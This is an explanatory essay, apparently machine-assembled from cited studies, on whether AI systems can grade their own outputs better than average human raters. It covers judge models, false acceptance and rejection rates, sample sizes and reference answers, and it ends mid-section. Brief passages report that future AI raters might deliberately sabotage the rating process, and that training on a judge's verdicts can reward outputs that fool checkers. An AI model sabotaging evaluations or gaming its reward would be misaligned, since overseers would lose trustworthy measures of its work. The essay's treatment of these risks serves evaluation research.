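# Can AI systems check their own work better than average human raters?

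## What the claim says

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece, after training on a large amount of human writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their answers range from excellent to false, so the companies that build them need a way to judge them. At first, the companies mostly paid people to do this. Now they also use models, and sometimes a model grades its own answers. The forecast is that AI systems will eventually check their own work better than average human raters can.

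The claim can be read in two ways. On the grading reading, a person and a model judge the same outputs, all written by the model, and the model is right more often. On the self-knowledge reading, the model and people each estimate how well they do and where they go wrong, judging only their own work, and the model's estimates are more accurate. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) describes an experiment that provides the human half of this second comparison. Participants answered questions in sets of twelve and estimated their own score after each set.

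A system could satisfy the self-knowledge reading and fail the grading reading. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 50 right and predicts a score of 50. Its prediction is accurate, but it may still be unable to pick out the 50 correct answers, and a person marking all 100 could easily do better. The self-knowledge reading depends largely on calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. Most of the practical interest is in the grading reading, because whether a company still needs human raters depends on it.

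### Who grades the answers now

Developers use human ratings to train AI models as well as to measure them. The training technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all use it, according to AI Now Institute's *america already has an ai underclass*. After a model has learned from a large body of text, raters score its answers or pick the better of two. Developers turn those ratings into a numerical reward, usually by training a separate model to predict them, and then adjust the language model to produce more of whatever earns a high reward. The raters' mistakes therefore end up in the product. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues warn in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that if raters cannot tell a true answer from a merely convincing one, training may reward the convincing one.

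Human raters have varied backgrounds. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a Guardian investigation of GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies many of Google's raters. The firm employs generalists and "super raters", and the number of super raters grew from 25 in 2023 to almost 2,000. Most of the early recruits were teachers, including one of the first 25, who had worked in elementary schools for nearly a decade (Fraizer, 2025). Others were writers or had doctorates in physics. One rater described doing dozens of tasks a day, with ten minutes for each.

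A judge model is a language model used to grade an output, its own or another's. As Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) describe in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, the judge receives one answer, a pair or a list, together with a criterion such as relevance or safety, and sometimes a reference text to compare against. It returns a score, a ranking or a label, often with an explanation. Developers use these verdicts to measure a system's performance, to train models in place of human ratings, and to label data. When a model grades its own output, it is performing a self-check.

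One reason to replace human raters with AI is to save money. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, citing Mercor's own survey of salary data, reports that simple rating tasks pay $12 to $25 an hour and work for licensed professionals in medicine, law and finance pays $75 to $200. Chehbouni and colleagues accept that a judge model is generally cheaper than human raters, though some evaluations with judge models cost more.

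Researchers also use AI raters when there is too much material for people to code by hand. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a trial of a conversational agent, produced 17,930 turns of conversation. The researchers let a model code a field only if its agreement with a human answer key came within 0.05 of the agreement between two human coders. A mid-priced model qualified for ten of the twelve fields, and a more capable one handled the other two.

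Raters also cannot follow some of the work they are asked to judge. ACM Queue compares evaluating a stronger model to a student marking the teacher's solution. Google's contractors could previously skip a question on a subject such as cardiology if they had no scientific background. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* reports that Google withdrew the option and told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. A judge model that knows some cardiology could improve on those ratings without being very good.

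None of this shows that AI models judge well when they replace human raters. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that researchers also once praised Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, as cheap and scalable, and that the quality of its data later declined. They add that human ratings are inconsistent because researchers define their criteria loosely and instruct raters vaguely. A judge model can therefore match human ratings without being correct. *Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control* (2026), a study of raters who grade spoken descriptions of video, recommends testing AI raters against expert ground truth instead of relying on agreement statistics alone.

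### Better than whom, and by when

"Average human" can mean at least four kinds of rater, each making the claim harder to support than the last: a crowdworker who signs up through an online platform, a paid contractor, a non-expert with training or practice at the task, and a typical expert.

In one study, an AI checker clearly outperformed crowdworkers at judging accuracy. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to users and asked whether each was accurate. They scored each verdict against a reference answer, which can be a fact, a measured outcome or an expert ruling; in this study it was a label from high-quality human raters. Crowdworkers from the platform Prolific, screened for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking, were right 75.1% of the time. An AI checker that searched the web and took a majority vote over many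 runs was right 87.7% of the time. The team had trained this checker specially for the task, so the result is direct evidence about judge models but only indirect evidence about self-checks.

In the same study, when several crowdworkers vote on each sentence, the majority is right 80.6% of the time, so beating the average rater is not the same as beating a group of average raters. Practice also matters. In a later wave, after members of the rater pool had gained experience, single raters working without AI help were right 82.7% of the time. Some of their improvement may come from taking more time rather than from skill, because raters in the later experiments worked at about half the earlier pace, roughly 13 sentences an hour against 25. The AI was still more accurate, but its lead over a single rater had shrunk from about thirteen points to five.

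Paid contractors are harder to classify. They earn more than most crowdworkers and pass more screening, but conditions vary. HR Grapevine (2025) reports that GlobalLogic's super raters earned $28 to $32 an hour if the firm hired them directly and $18 to $22 if they came through a subcontractor. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which draws on reporting by 404 Media, reports that contractors lost work on OpenAI projects because they had used AI to do the rating. Another contractor, who had trained models for several firms, admitted to choosing answers at random or picking the worse one on purpose. A model that outperforms such raters has not outperformed human judgement, and where a rater secretly used a chatbot, the supposed human baseline consists of AI ratings.

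*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a study of what individual components inside a model do, compared two judge models with three graduate students in language technology. The students annotated 50 items for each of two tasks. The study used the Alternative Annotator Test, a statistical procedure for deciding whether a model can stand in for one member of a group of human annotators. One judge model qualified as a substitute for two of the three students, and the other qualified for all three. Passing the test does not prove that a model judges better, because the test measures agreement with the rest of the group and gives the model a small allowance.

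The evidence on experts is mixed. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews by people and by three leading models of late 2025, all of papers from the Nature family of journals. The top-rated human reviewer's criticisms were correct 92.3% of the time. The models' rates were 6 to 10 percentage points lower, although their correct criticisms tended to be more significant. All three models did better overall than the lowest-rated human reviewer. The typical expert presumably falls between the two human reviewers, so the study doesn't settle whether the models are better than the average expert. It also tested the models on other people's papers, not their own work.

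The word "eventually" makes the claim hard to refute because it sets no deadline. *2025 in AI predictions* collects forecasts that carry dates, including Julian Schrittwieser's that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. That date has passed, so anyone who accepts a test for "autonomously" can score the forecast. The claim about self-checking could still be true even if every model today failed at checking its own work and models kept failing for another decade. Success can confirm it for a particular task and a particular kind of rater. A serious argument against it would need a reason to think that some obstacle will remain however capable models become.

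### Two kinds of mistake

A judge can go wrong by passing a bad output or by rejecting a good one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, illustrate their argument with a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If a model produces 100 outputs, of which 60 are right, such a judge would on average sort them like this:

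| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong outputs | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the judge passes, here 12 out of 40. The false rejection rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects, here 6 out of 60. Overall, the judge is correct on 82 of the 100 outputs. Another judge could also get 82 correct by rejecting 18 right outputs and passing no wrong ones. That judge would be much better for safety inspection, though its extra rejections would be irritating in editing.

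When real judge models disagree with human raters, they tend to be harsher. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), a human expert gave consistently higher marks than the judge model, and the gap was widest on the outputs that the judge rated worst. The expert could see the judge's scores while marking, which probably brought the two sets of marks closer together. According to the paper, harshness is the safer bias for a safety-critical screening tool. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), when a model judging mathematical and medical answers disagreed with the majority of four human annotators, it almost always called an answer incorrect that they had called correct.

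Which mistakes matter depends on what "check" means. If it means deciding whether to act on a single answer, accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones both matter, and false acceptance matters most where a bad answer does harm. Picking the best of five drafts only requires ranking them correctly, so a judge can score every draft one point too low without affecting the choice.

Estimating an overall success rate is a different task. In the table, the judge passes 66 outputs when only 60 are right, so it overestimates the model's success rate. If 90 had been right, it would have passed 84, an underestimate. If 75 had been right, the two kinds of mistake would have cancelled out and the estimate would have been exact, even though the judge would still have misjudged about 15 outputs in every 100. A model might therefore be better than people at estimating how often it succeeds but worse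 at finding its failures.

### Checking well and certifying

For this forecast, certification means a bound on a system's error rate that an outside party has good reason to rely on. A judge can outperform every human rater on average without providing such a bound.

The table shows why this is a separate achievement. Its reader knows that 60 outputs were right. In practice a user sees only that the judge passed 66. Lee and colleagues use a standard correction to get from one to the other:

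true share right = (share passed − false acceptance rate) ÷ (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate)

With the numbers above, that is (0.66 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.60, which is the correct figure. The method estimates the two error rates from a sample of outputs that people have also labelled. For a judge like this one that passes 30% of outputs, getting an interval less than ten percentage points wide requires about 200 of these human labels, even if the judge can grade an unlimited number of outputs. Past a certain point, running the judge more often doesn't narrow the interval, and only more human labels will.

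*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) observes that researchers routinely treat raw judge scores as estimates of a model's quality, without correcting for the judge's errors or giving a confidence interval. It also shows that the correction can mislead when the error rates used don't match the judge's error rates on the outputs being scored. This risk grows as the judge gets weaker, because the correction divides by a number that approaches zero, which magnifies any mismatch.

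A checker with good average accuracy can also do badly on some items, so a bound that holds for the whole collection may not hold for part of it. The checker that Jain and colleagues built was right 87.7% of the time overall. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the crowdworkers' majority vote.

A model's report of its own error rate is another self-check, so it helps only people who already trust the model's self-checks. An outside party needs either human labels or an external check, which is a test whose result does not depend on the model's judgement, such as running a program to see whether it works. Jain and colleagues add that future systems might learn to sabotage the rating process deliberately, and they argue against fully trusting AI raters of that kind until people have better ways to monitor them. Developers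 who moved all their routine grading to models might therefore still need people to train and evaluate the AI raters, as they do today.

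## What would have to be measured to show it

To test whether a model grades its own work better than average human raters, researchers establish which of its outputs are right, have the model and a group of raters judge them without seeing the correct answers, and compare the mistakes. Whether the result supports the forecast depends on details that most studies leave out because they are expensive to include.

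The reference answers should not come from the model or the human raters being compared. If crowdworkers supply them, a model that spots an error they overlooked is marked wrong. If the model or a closely related one supplies them, the model gets credit for missing errors that the reference answers also miss. More self-evaluation can't replace outside labels, and *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) offers a proof of this for calibration.

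The test items should be errors that the model made in ordinary work. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, explains why mistakes planted in correct text or wrong answers taken from another model measure the wrong thing, although they are much easier to get. A model's errors and its checks come from the same training, so it may tend to overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes. Han cites experiments in which models missed most of their own errors but caught the same errors when the text appeared to come from elsewhere.

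Han also proposes having the judge rule on each wrong output more than once. Suppose two judges each pass 30% of wrong outputs. The first has a 30% chance of passing any wrong output, while the second always passes the same 30%. Asking again would help only the first judge, but both would get the same score on a test with one verdict per output. Two verdicts per output are enough to estimate how strongly a judge's mistakes cluster on the same outputs. Han has tried the method only on simulated data.

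The test report also has to say who the human raters were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. It also asks for any differences between the human and AI tests. For the forecast, the report should also include the raters' time and pay, because a rater with ten minutes and a quota will miss things the same person would catch in an hour.

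Giving the model and the raters the same information is difficult. If the model can search the web, the raters need web search too, but without AI-generated answers. A model that checks its work in the same session may still have its notes from producing the answer. The researchers can either show the raters those notes, which tests judgment with the notes available, or have the model judge in a fresh session, which tests judgment without them.

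Results also need to be split by difficulty, because many easy outputs can hide failures on the hard ones, as happened with the Google DeepMind checker. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* makes a similar point about AI forecasting, where a perfect record means little if the questions are like whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate a judge's error rates separately for outputs grouped by the judge's confidence. A comparison with people would be fairer if the outputs were grouped by something outside both judges' control, such as how often the model fails the task over repeated attempts.

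Finally, the researchers should run the whole test again after the developer has trained the model using its own verdicts as the reward. This training removes the errors the judge detects and leaves, or even encourages, those it misses, so a false acceptance rate measured beforehand may be far too low afterwards. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026), an essay about AI in scientific peer review, argues that people can game any automated review policy that decides where attention goes. Training exploits the judge's errors in a similar way, without anyone intending it. The human raters must also judge the retrained model's outputs, because text that has become better at passing the model's check may also have become better at fooling people.

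### Why accuracy alone misleads

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and 95% of them are right. One judge accepts everything. A group of human raters catches 60% of the errors and wrongly rejects 10% of the right outputs.

| | Right outputs accepted (of 950) | Wrong outputs caught (of 50) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 950 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Human raters | 855 | 30 | 88.5% |

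The judge that approves every output is 6.5 points more accurate than the human raters, because right outputs are so common that the raters' 95 false alarms outnumber the 30 errors they catch. If the model were right less than about 86% of the time, the same raters would be more accurate. So as the model gets better at its tasks, it becomes easier for a judge to beat human raters on accuracy without checking anything.

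The raters are still worth having if letting an error through is more than about 3.2 times as harmful as rejecting a right output. If a test reports both error rates instead of a single accuracy figure, readers can weigh each kind of error by the harm it would do in their own case.

A trader made the same point in the comments on *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025*, a question on the prediction market Manifold. An airport scanner that always reports "no bomb" would be right on nearly every bag, but nobody would say it had outperformed human screeners who did better on the few bags with bombs.

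Real judge models show a milder form of the problem. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when judging GPT-5.5, but a judge that accepted every answer would have been right 80.5% of the time, because GPT-5.5 had answered that share of the questions correctly. On MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images, GPT-5.5 as a judge accepted 84% of right answers, but also 40% of wrong ones. These figures show how accuracy overstates a judge's ability, but they don't measure how well models check their own work, because the models were judging each other.

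### How many outputs it would take

Suppose that human raters pass 20% of wrong outputs and the model passes 15%. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, and they accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. If the raters and the model judge separate sets of outputs, the standard calculation is:

wrong outputs per group = 7.85 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 900

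The 7.85 follows from the 80% and the 5%. The terms in brackets reflect how much each measured rate would vary by chance. Because the calculation divides by the square of the difference, detecting a difference half as large would take roughly four times as many outputs.

Only wrong outputs count towards the 900, and researchers don't know in advance which outputs are wrong. If the model errs on 5% of tasks, they have to determine whether about 18,000 outputs are correct to find 900 errors, and two separate groups would need 36,000. Jain and colleagues' later raters managed 13 sentences an hour. At that rate, one person would need nearly 1,400 hours to check 18,000 sentences once, and reference answers normally need more than one person.

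A paired design, in which both judges rule on the same outputs, brings the number down. One set of outputs then serves for both, which already halves the total. Pairing can also cut the size of that set, because outputs that both judges pass or both catch don't help to show which judge is better. The calculation becomes:

wrong outputs = 7.85 × (share on which the judges disagree − 0.05²) ÷ 0.05²

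If the two judges' mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on 29% of the wrong outputs, and about 900 wrong outputs are still needed. If they overlook many of the same errors, say 10% of the wrong outputs, they disagree on only 15%. About 460 wrong outputs are then enough, so roughly 9,300 outputs have to be checked for correctness instead of 36,000.

This is still a minimum. The forecast is about average raters, so the study has to sample raters as well as outputs. A hundred people judging a hundred outputs each would give a better estimate of people in general than ten people judging a thousand each. Splitting the results by difficulty requires still more data, since each level needs its own few hundred errors.

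It is safer to give raters right and wrong outputs in their natural proportions than to give them the wrong outputs plus an equal number of right ones. People who see an error in every second item may search harder than people who see one in twenty. Keeping the natural proportions takes more work, because raters spend most of their time on outputs with nothing wrong.

Another shortcut is to look for errors where the model reports low confidence. Choi and colleagues warn that this misses too many of the model's confident errors, which probably matter most for a self-check, so they sample from every level of confidence. With 200 labels, their estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy was typically off by 2.5 percentage points when they drew from each level in proportion to its size, and by 4.6 points when they drew equally from each level.

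Judge models can't do much of the labelling either. Choi and colleagues compared using human labels to correct a judge's pass rate, as Lee and colleagues do, with using them to check outputs directly. Correcting the judge's pass rate was the better use of the labels in only 6 of 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro. Even those six results don't count the labels that researchers would need to find enough wrong outputs. Shen and colleagues get more from combining human labels with a judge. They estimate a model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, from a small set with expert labels and a much larger set labelled only by the judge, and they restrict the judge's error rates to the range that the expert labels make plausible. With outputs grouped by the judge's confidence, this cut the mean squared error of the estimate by up to about 30% compared with the best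 alternative they tried. The gains were largest where expert labels were scarce, but the method still needs some.

These measurements get harder as models improve. At an error rate of 1%, researchers would have to verify about 90,000 outputs to find 900 wrong ones. Wang, an independent researcher, derives a similar result for calibration, which is what the self-knowledge reading needs. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, he estimates that the smallest calibration gap researchers could reliably measure is about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for accuracy. If a sample is expected to contain fewer than about one error, no method can detect that the model's confidence is off. For example, an audit of 500 tasks could not detect miscalibration in a model that fails once in 1,000 tasks.

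### Where the truth can come from

Each of those outputs needs a reference answer, including in fields where ordinary raters can't follow the work. There are several ways to get one, and each has a weakness.

Formal proof is the strictest check. A mathematician or a model writes the argument in a language that a small program can check line by line, and the program accepts it only if every step follows. But the program checks only the statement as written. If someone has translated the original problem badly, a valid proof may establish the wrong thing, and a person still has to notice the error. Most work, such as a legal memo or a diagnosis, has no formal version.

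Running a program and seeing what it does can be used much more widely. But tests try only some possible inputs, so wrong code can pass, and a badly written test can fail correct code. Benchmark answer keys have had such faults.

Sometimes researchers can wait for an outcome that shows whether the work was right. A forecast comes true or doesn't, and a repaired machine keeps running or breaks down. No model can have learned the answer in training, because the answer didn't exist yet. For a similar reason, *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, which compares AI evaluations of papers with human ones, plans to use papers that nobody has evaluated publicly. Outcomes are noisy, however. An event correctly given a 70% chance still doesn't happen three times in ten. Outcomes may also measure the wrong thing, and the same study cautions that where a paper is published is not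 the same as its true quality.

Researchers can be certain about planted errors because they put them there themselves. They can plant errors even in work that few raters understand, as long as an expert writes them. Planted errors are poor test items for a self-check, for the reason Han gives, and are better used to test the experts who set the reference answers. If those experts miss a fifth of the planted errors, they are probably missing a good share of the natural ones too.

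That leaves expert panels, which most subjects will need. Two or more experts judge each output separately, with as much time as they want, and another settles disagreements. Experts are expensive and can share a mistaken belief, and human labels are noisy. When errors are rare, even a little noise distorts the results a lot. Suppose the panel catches all 50 errors in the 1,000 outputs from before but also marks 2% of the right outputs, or 19, as wrong. The reference now lists 69 wrong outputs. A perfect judge would accept those 19, so its measured false acceptance rate would be 28%. With distortion that large, the panel's labels couldn't support a comparison between rates of 15% and 20%.

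A second panel can fix this with fairly little work by rechecking everything that the first panel called wrong, which in this case means 69 outputs instead of 1,000. It should also recheck outputs that the first panel passed but either judge rejected. Rechecking only the cases where the model disagreed would give the model a second chance that the human raters didn't get.

### Forecasts that people have already made

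Neither Metaculus, a forecasting site, nor the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, appears to have a question on whether AI systems can check their own outputs better than people can. The closest is a Metaculus (2023) question about the year by which AI will resolve the site's yes-or-no questions, which means deciding from the evidence how each one turned out. That is a form of checking, but not of the AI's own work. The answer for 2025 was No. In June 2026 the forecasts were 70% for 2030, 91% for 2035 and 90% for 2040, which is inconsistent if each year is a deadline, because the forecast for 2040 should then be at least as high as the one for 2035. Metaculus also annulled a question about when an AI program would be better than humans at making forecasts on the site.

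*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) mostly forecasts what AI will achieve. The median expert gives a 60% chance that by 2040 AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. We can infer little from such a forecast about whether the same system could tell its good proofs from its bad ones.

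The Manifold question comes closest to a comparison with average human judges. It concerns a prediction by the AI researcher Richard Ngo that neural networks would do better than most peer reviewers by the end of 2025. Traders put the chance at 70% in May 2025 and 73% in August. AI would have to beat the median reviewer for a recent ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, both at writing reviews that people prefer and at spotting important errors. If Ngo thought it had done only one, the market would resolve at 50%.

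The traders disagreed about what this meant. Some expected a Yes because human reviewing is so bad, and the question's author estimated that over 10% of the reviews he had glanced through made no substantial comment on the paper. The trader with the bomb example replied that much of the value of peer review lies in the few papers with serious technical flaws. Evidence about AI could not have settled whether to judge reviewers on the typical paper or on the rare bad one. The human baseline was also changing. Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* relays an analysis that classed about one in five reviews for the 2026 conference as entirely AI-generated. The question's author had said he would use the most recent ICLR where humans did the reviewing, but the market's result still depends on Ngo's opinion rather than on a measurement.

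A question that a measurement could settle might read like this:

> Will a study published before 1 January 2030 show that a language model judges its own answers to factual questions better than paid, trained raters who are not experts in the subject?

It would resolve to Yes if a team independent of the model's developer published a study on these terms:

1. The model answers questions that real users have asked. Its answers include at least 500 wrong ones, in their natural proportion.
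2. Two subject experts judge each answer without seeing either judge's verdict, and a third settles disagreements. A second panel rechecks every answer that the first calls wrong, and every answer that the first passes but the model or a rater rejects.
3. At least 100 raters take part. They have the same documents and search tools as the model but no AI help, with up to 15 minutes for each answer and pay of at least $20 an hour.
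4. The model's false acceptance rate is lower than the raters' average, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. Its false rejection rate is at most two percentage points higher than theirs.
5. The model also has the lower false acceptance rate on the harder half of the questions, ranked by how often it fails them over ten attempts.
6. The results hold when the team repeats the test after a round of training that used the model's own verdicts as the reward.

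The last term would probably lead the team to use an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and retrain. If several studies qualified, the result would come from the one with the most wrong answers. If none did, the question should be annulled, because otherwise a No might only mean that nobody had funded such a study.

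## Arguments from theory

The most familiar theoretical argument that AI systems can check their own work better than average human raters is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Some very large numbers are too hard for any existing computer to split into prime factors, but a laptop can multiply the proposed factors and see whether they give the original number. A model that often fails to produce the right answer might therefore still recognise it.

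### When checking is cheaper than producing

The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a striking example in 1977. It concerns matrices, which are grids of numbers that computers multiply constantly. For two grids with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the standard method takes a billion multiplications. Suppose a program claims that the product of A and B is C. The obvious check is to multiply A and B again, which costs as much as the original job. Freivalds' test is much cheaper:

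1. Toss a coin 1,000 times to make a random vector r, a list of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. If the two final lists differ, reject C. If they match, start again with a new random vector.

Multiplying a grid by a vector takes about a million multiplications, so one trial takes three million and 20 trials take 60 million, or 6% as many as recomputing. For grids ten times as wide and ten times as tall, 20 trials take 0.6% as many multiplications as recomputing.

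A correct product always passes, while a wrong one passes each trial with a probability of at most 1/2. For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (2, 0) and (1, 5). The true product has the rows (4, 10) and (10, 20), but the program reports the last entry as 21. With the vector (1, 0), both sides equal (4, 10), because the faulty column is multiplied by zero. With (0, 1), one side gives (10, 20) and the other (10, 21), which exposes the error. Two of the four possible vectors expose it.

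The same reasoning works for a grid of any size. Suppose a column contains an error and every coin toss except that column's has already been made. Changing the remaining toss from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides, in the row with the error, by exactly the size of the error. The difference can't be zero in both cases, so at least one of the two outcomes reveals the error. After 20 trials, the chance of missing it is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or less than one in a million.

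This bound holds for every wrong product, whatever caused the error, because the only randomness is in the coin tosses. The coins must be tossed after the program has given its final answer. Each trial uses new tosses, so the trials are independent and their probabilities multiply. An outside party can rely on the test without knowing anything about the program, so certification is easy for this task.

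Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed the idea into a general theory of program checking. UC Davis' *Lecture 10* defines a checker by two conditions. If the program is right on all inputs, the checker must always report that it is correct. If the program is wrong on the given input, the checker must report a bug with very high probability. If the program is right on that input but wrong on others, the checker may give either verdict. Mori and Itoh explain in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers* that the checker may run the program as often as it needs but may not assume that the outputs are correct.

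A research project listed on Grantome, a database of grants, contrasts checking a program's answers with formal verification, which proves before a program runs that it will be right on all inputs. A checker verifies one answer at a time. This guarantee is weaker, but it doesn't require anyone to understand the program, which makes checking attractive for language models.

A program that is right on most inputs can sometimes be used to correct its own errors. MIT's *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* covers methods that make such a program reliable on all inputs. Suppose a program should multiply a number by 7 and keep the last three digits, but it fails on 5% of inputs, including 412. To get the answer for 412, you can choose a random number r from 0 to 999 and run the program on r and then on the last three digits of 412 + r. If both results are right, subtracting the first from the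 second gives the answer for 412. Each input is random when considered alone, so the program has only a 5% chance of failing on each, and it gets both right at least 90% of the time. After 15 rounds with fresh random numbers, the most common answer is wrong in at most about one in 30,000 cases.

The method works because the random number moves the question away from the inputs the program gets wrong. Rewording a question for a language model doesn't do this, because the subject stays the same. Nobody knows how to split a question about a patient into two random, unrelated questions whose answers combine into a diagnosis. According to the MIT notes, the method works only for certain classes of functions. Even for numerical software, it needs some adaptation. Wasserman and Blum's *Software reliability via run-time result-checking* discusses how to modify checkers for systems that work in real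 time and with real numbers.

The results of many tasks are easy to test. One can substitute a solution back into an equation, or check whether a school timetable puts any teacher in two rooms at once. But the easy test may cover only part of the claim. A few additions can confirm that a delivery route is shorter than 500 kilometres, while confirming that no shorter route exists can be as hard as finding the best route.

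Essays and diagnoses have no test of this kind. A checker can confirm that the quotations in an essay are real and that a diagnosis fits the blood results, but the essay may still be poorly argued and another disease may fit the same results. Gutiérrez (2026) makes a similar distinction in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*. Some false claims are easy to catch because they contain arithmetic errors or contradict a cited source, and others take about as much expertise to catch as to avoid. In the introduction, Gutiérrez says he will explain why verification is fundamentally easier than generation, but he later concludes that it isn't always easier.

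A further problem with using this argument for the forecast is that people can also run tests that are easy to run, so in those cases it hardly matters who judges better. When no such test exists, the argument favours neither side. It does support the forecast in a practical way, because a model can write and run a test program in less time than a rater needs to read the task. But the model still has to choose the right test, and a person may have to notice when it hasn't.

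### Learning from raters and outdoing them

A model that judges essays or diagnoses depends on what it has learned from people's writing and ratings. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) describes five ways such a model could still do better than the people it learned from. It also separates four levels of "better": a smaller error than people make on average, than the average of their answers, than the best person, and than whoever is best on each question. The forecast requires only the first and lowest of these levels.

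The simplest way a model could beat the typical rater is by removing the noise in raters' scores. Suppose an essay deserves 70 points and three raters give it 60, 74 and 85. Their errors are 10, 4 and 15 points, or 9.7 on average, but their average score is 73, which is off by only 3. The error of an average is never larger than the average of the errors, so a model that has learned to give the average score can beat the typical rater without any information the raters lack.

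Yes-or-no verdicts work much the same way. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, all three are right on 51.2% of items and exactly two are right on another 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five such raters the majority is right 94.2% of the time, and with enough of them it would almost never be wrong.

Real raters share some of their mistakes. Suppose each rater is right on 80% of items overall, but a common misconception makes all of them wrong on the same 10% of items, and their errors on the rest are independent. A majority vote of three raters is then right 86.9% of the time and a vote of five 89.0%, but no number of raters can get past 90%. Voting lowers accuracy on questions that most people get wrong. If each rater is right only 40% of the time on some kind of question, and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three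 is right 35.2% of the time and a vote of five 31.7%.

In the Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, voting raised the crowdworkers' accuracy only from 75.1% to 80.6%, whereas voting among just three independent raters should have raised it to about 84.5%. The most likely explanation is that the crowdworkers tended to make mistakes on the same sentences.

Cunningham's next mechanism is specialisation. People tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts their writing will answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist, even though no single person is both. It will also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. Paid raters don't fit this pattern, because they judge whatever the company sends them. In Cunningham's example, two people answer every question, including those outside their experience. He conjectures that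 a model trained on both would learn a blend of their beliefs and would do worse than each person on the questions that person knew best. He suspects that training on answers by paid non-experts does similar harm, even though it improves most benchmark scores. A judge model may therefore have learned expert knowledge from books and poorer habits from ratings.

A model can also combine what different people know. Suppose a standard loaf rises 8 centimetres. One baker has found that old yeast reduces this to 5, and another that cold water reduces it to 6, but neither has tried both together. A model given both bakers' notes can subtract both losses and predict 3 centimetres. This works only if the two effects add up, as they do in Cunningham's mathematical version, and with real bread they might not. But a judge model that combines sources in this way could spot errors that none of its raters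 would have noticed.

The fourth mechanism is that a model may start from different assumptions about which patterns to expect. A model trained on astronomical records might pick up a cycle that no astronomer had recognised. If asked directly where Venus will be in June, it would still give the astronomers' answer, but if asked to complete an observer's log, it might give a better one. Cunningham had no clear example of a language model doing this. But if he is right that the wording matters, it probably matters for judge models too, since asking them which verdict a rater would give encourages them to repeat the rater's mistakes.

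Cunningham's last mechanism is tacit knowledge. People can recognise good work that they couldn't have produced and can't fully explain. Once a model has learned to predict their ratings, it can search for outputs that would earn high ones. He cites an experiment by Stiennon and colleagues in which people preferred a model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, though he cautions that the human writers may not have been aiming at what the raters rewarded. This mechanism counts against the forecast that AI systems will check their work better than raters do, because it can make a model write better than its raters while its judgement only copies theirs.

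Noise supports the forecast best, because it requires only that some of the raters' mistakes are random. A model that averages out those mistakes could beat a single average rater fairly easily. It wouldn't have much of an advantage over a panel, since a company can also average several people's ratings, at a higher price. Nor does averaging help the model where human opinion defines the right answer. Cunningham found the evidence unclear in 2023, partly because many benchmarks treated human labels as the truth.

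### Why a second check may add little

Repeated checks may catch errors that a model overlooks in its own work, but they help less when they tend to make the same mistakes.

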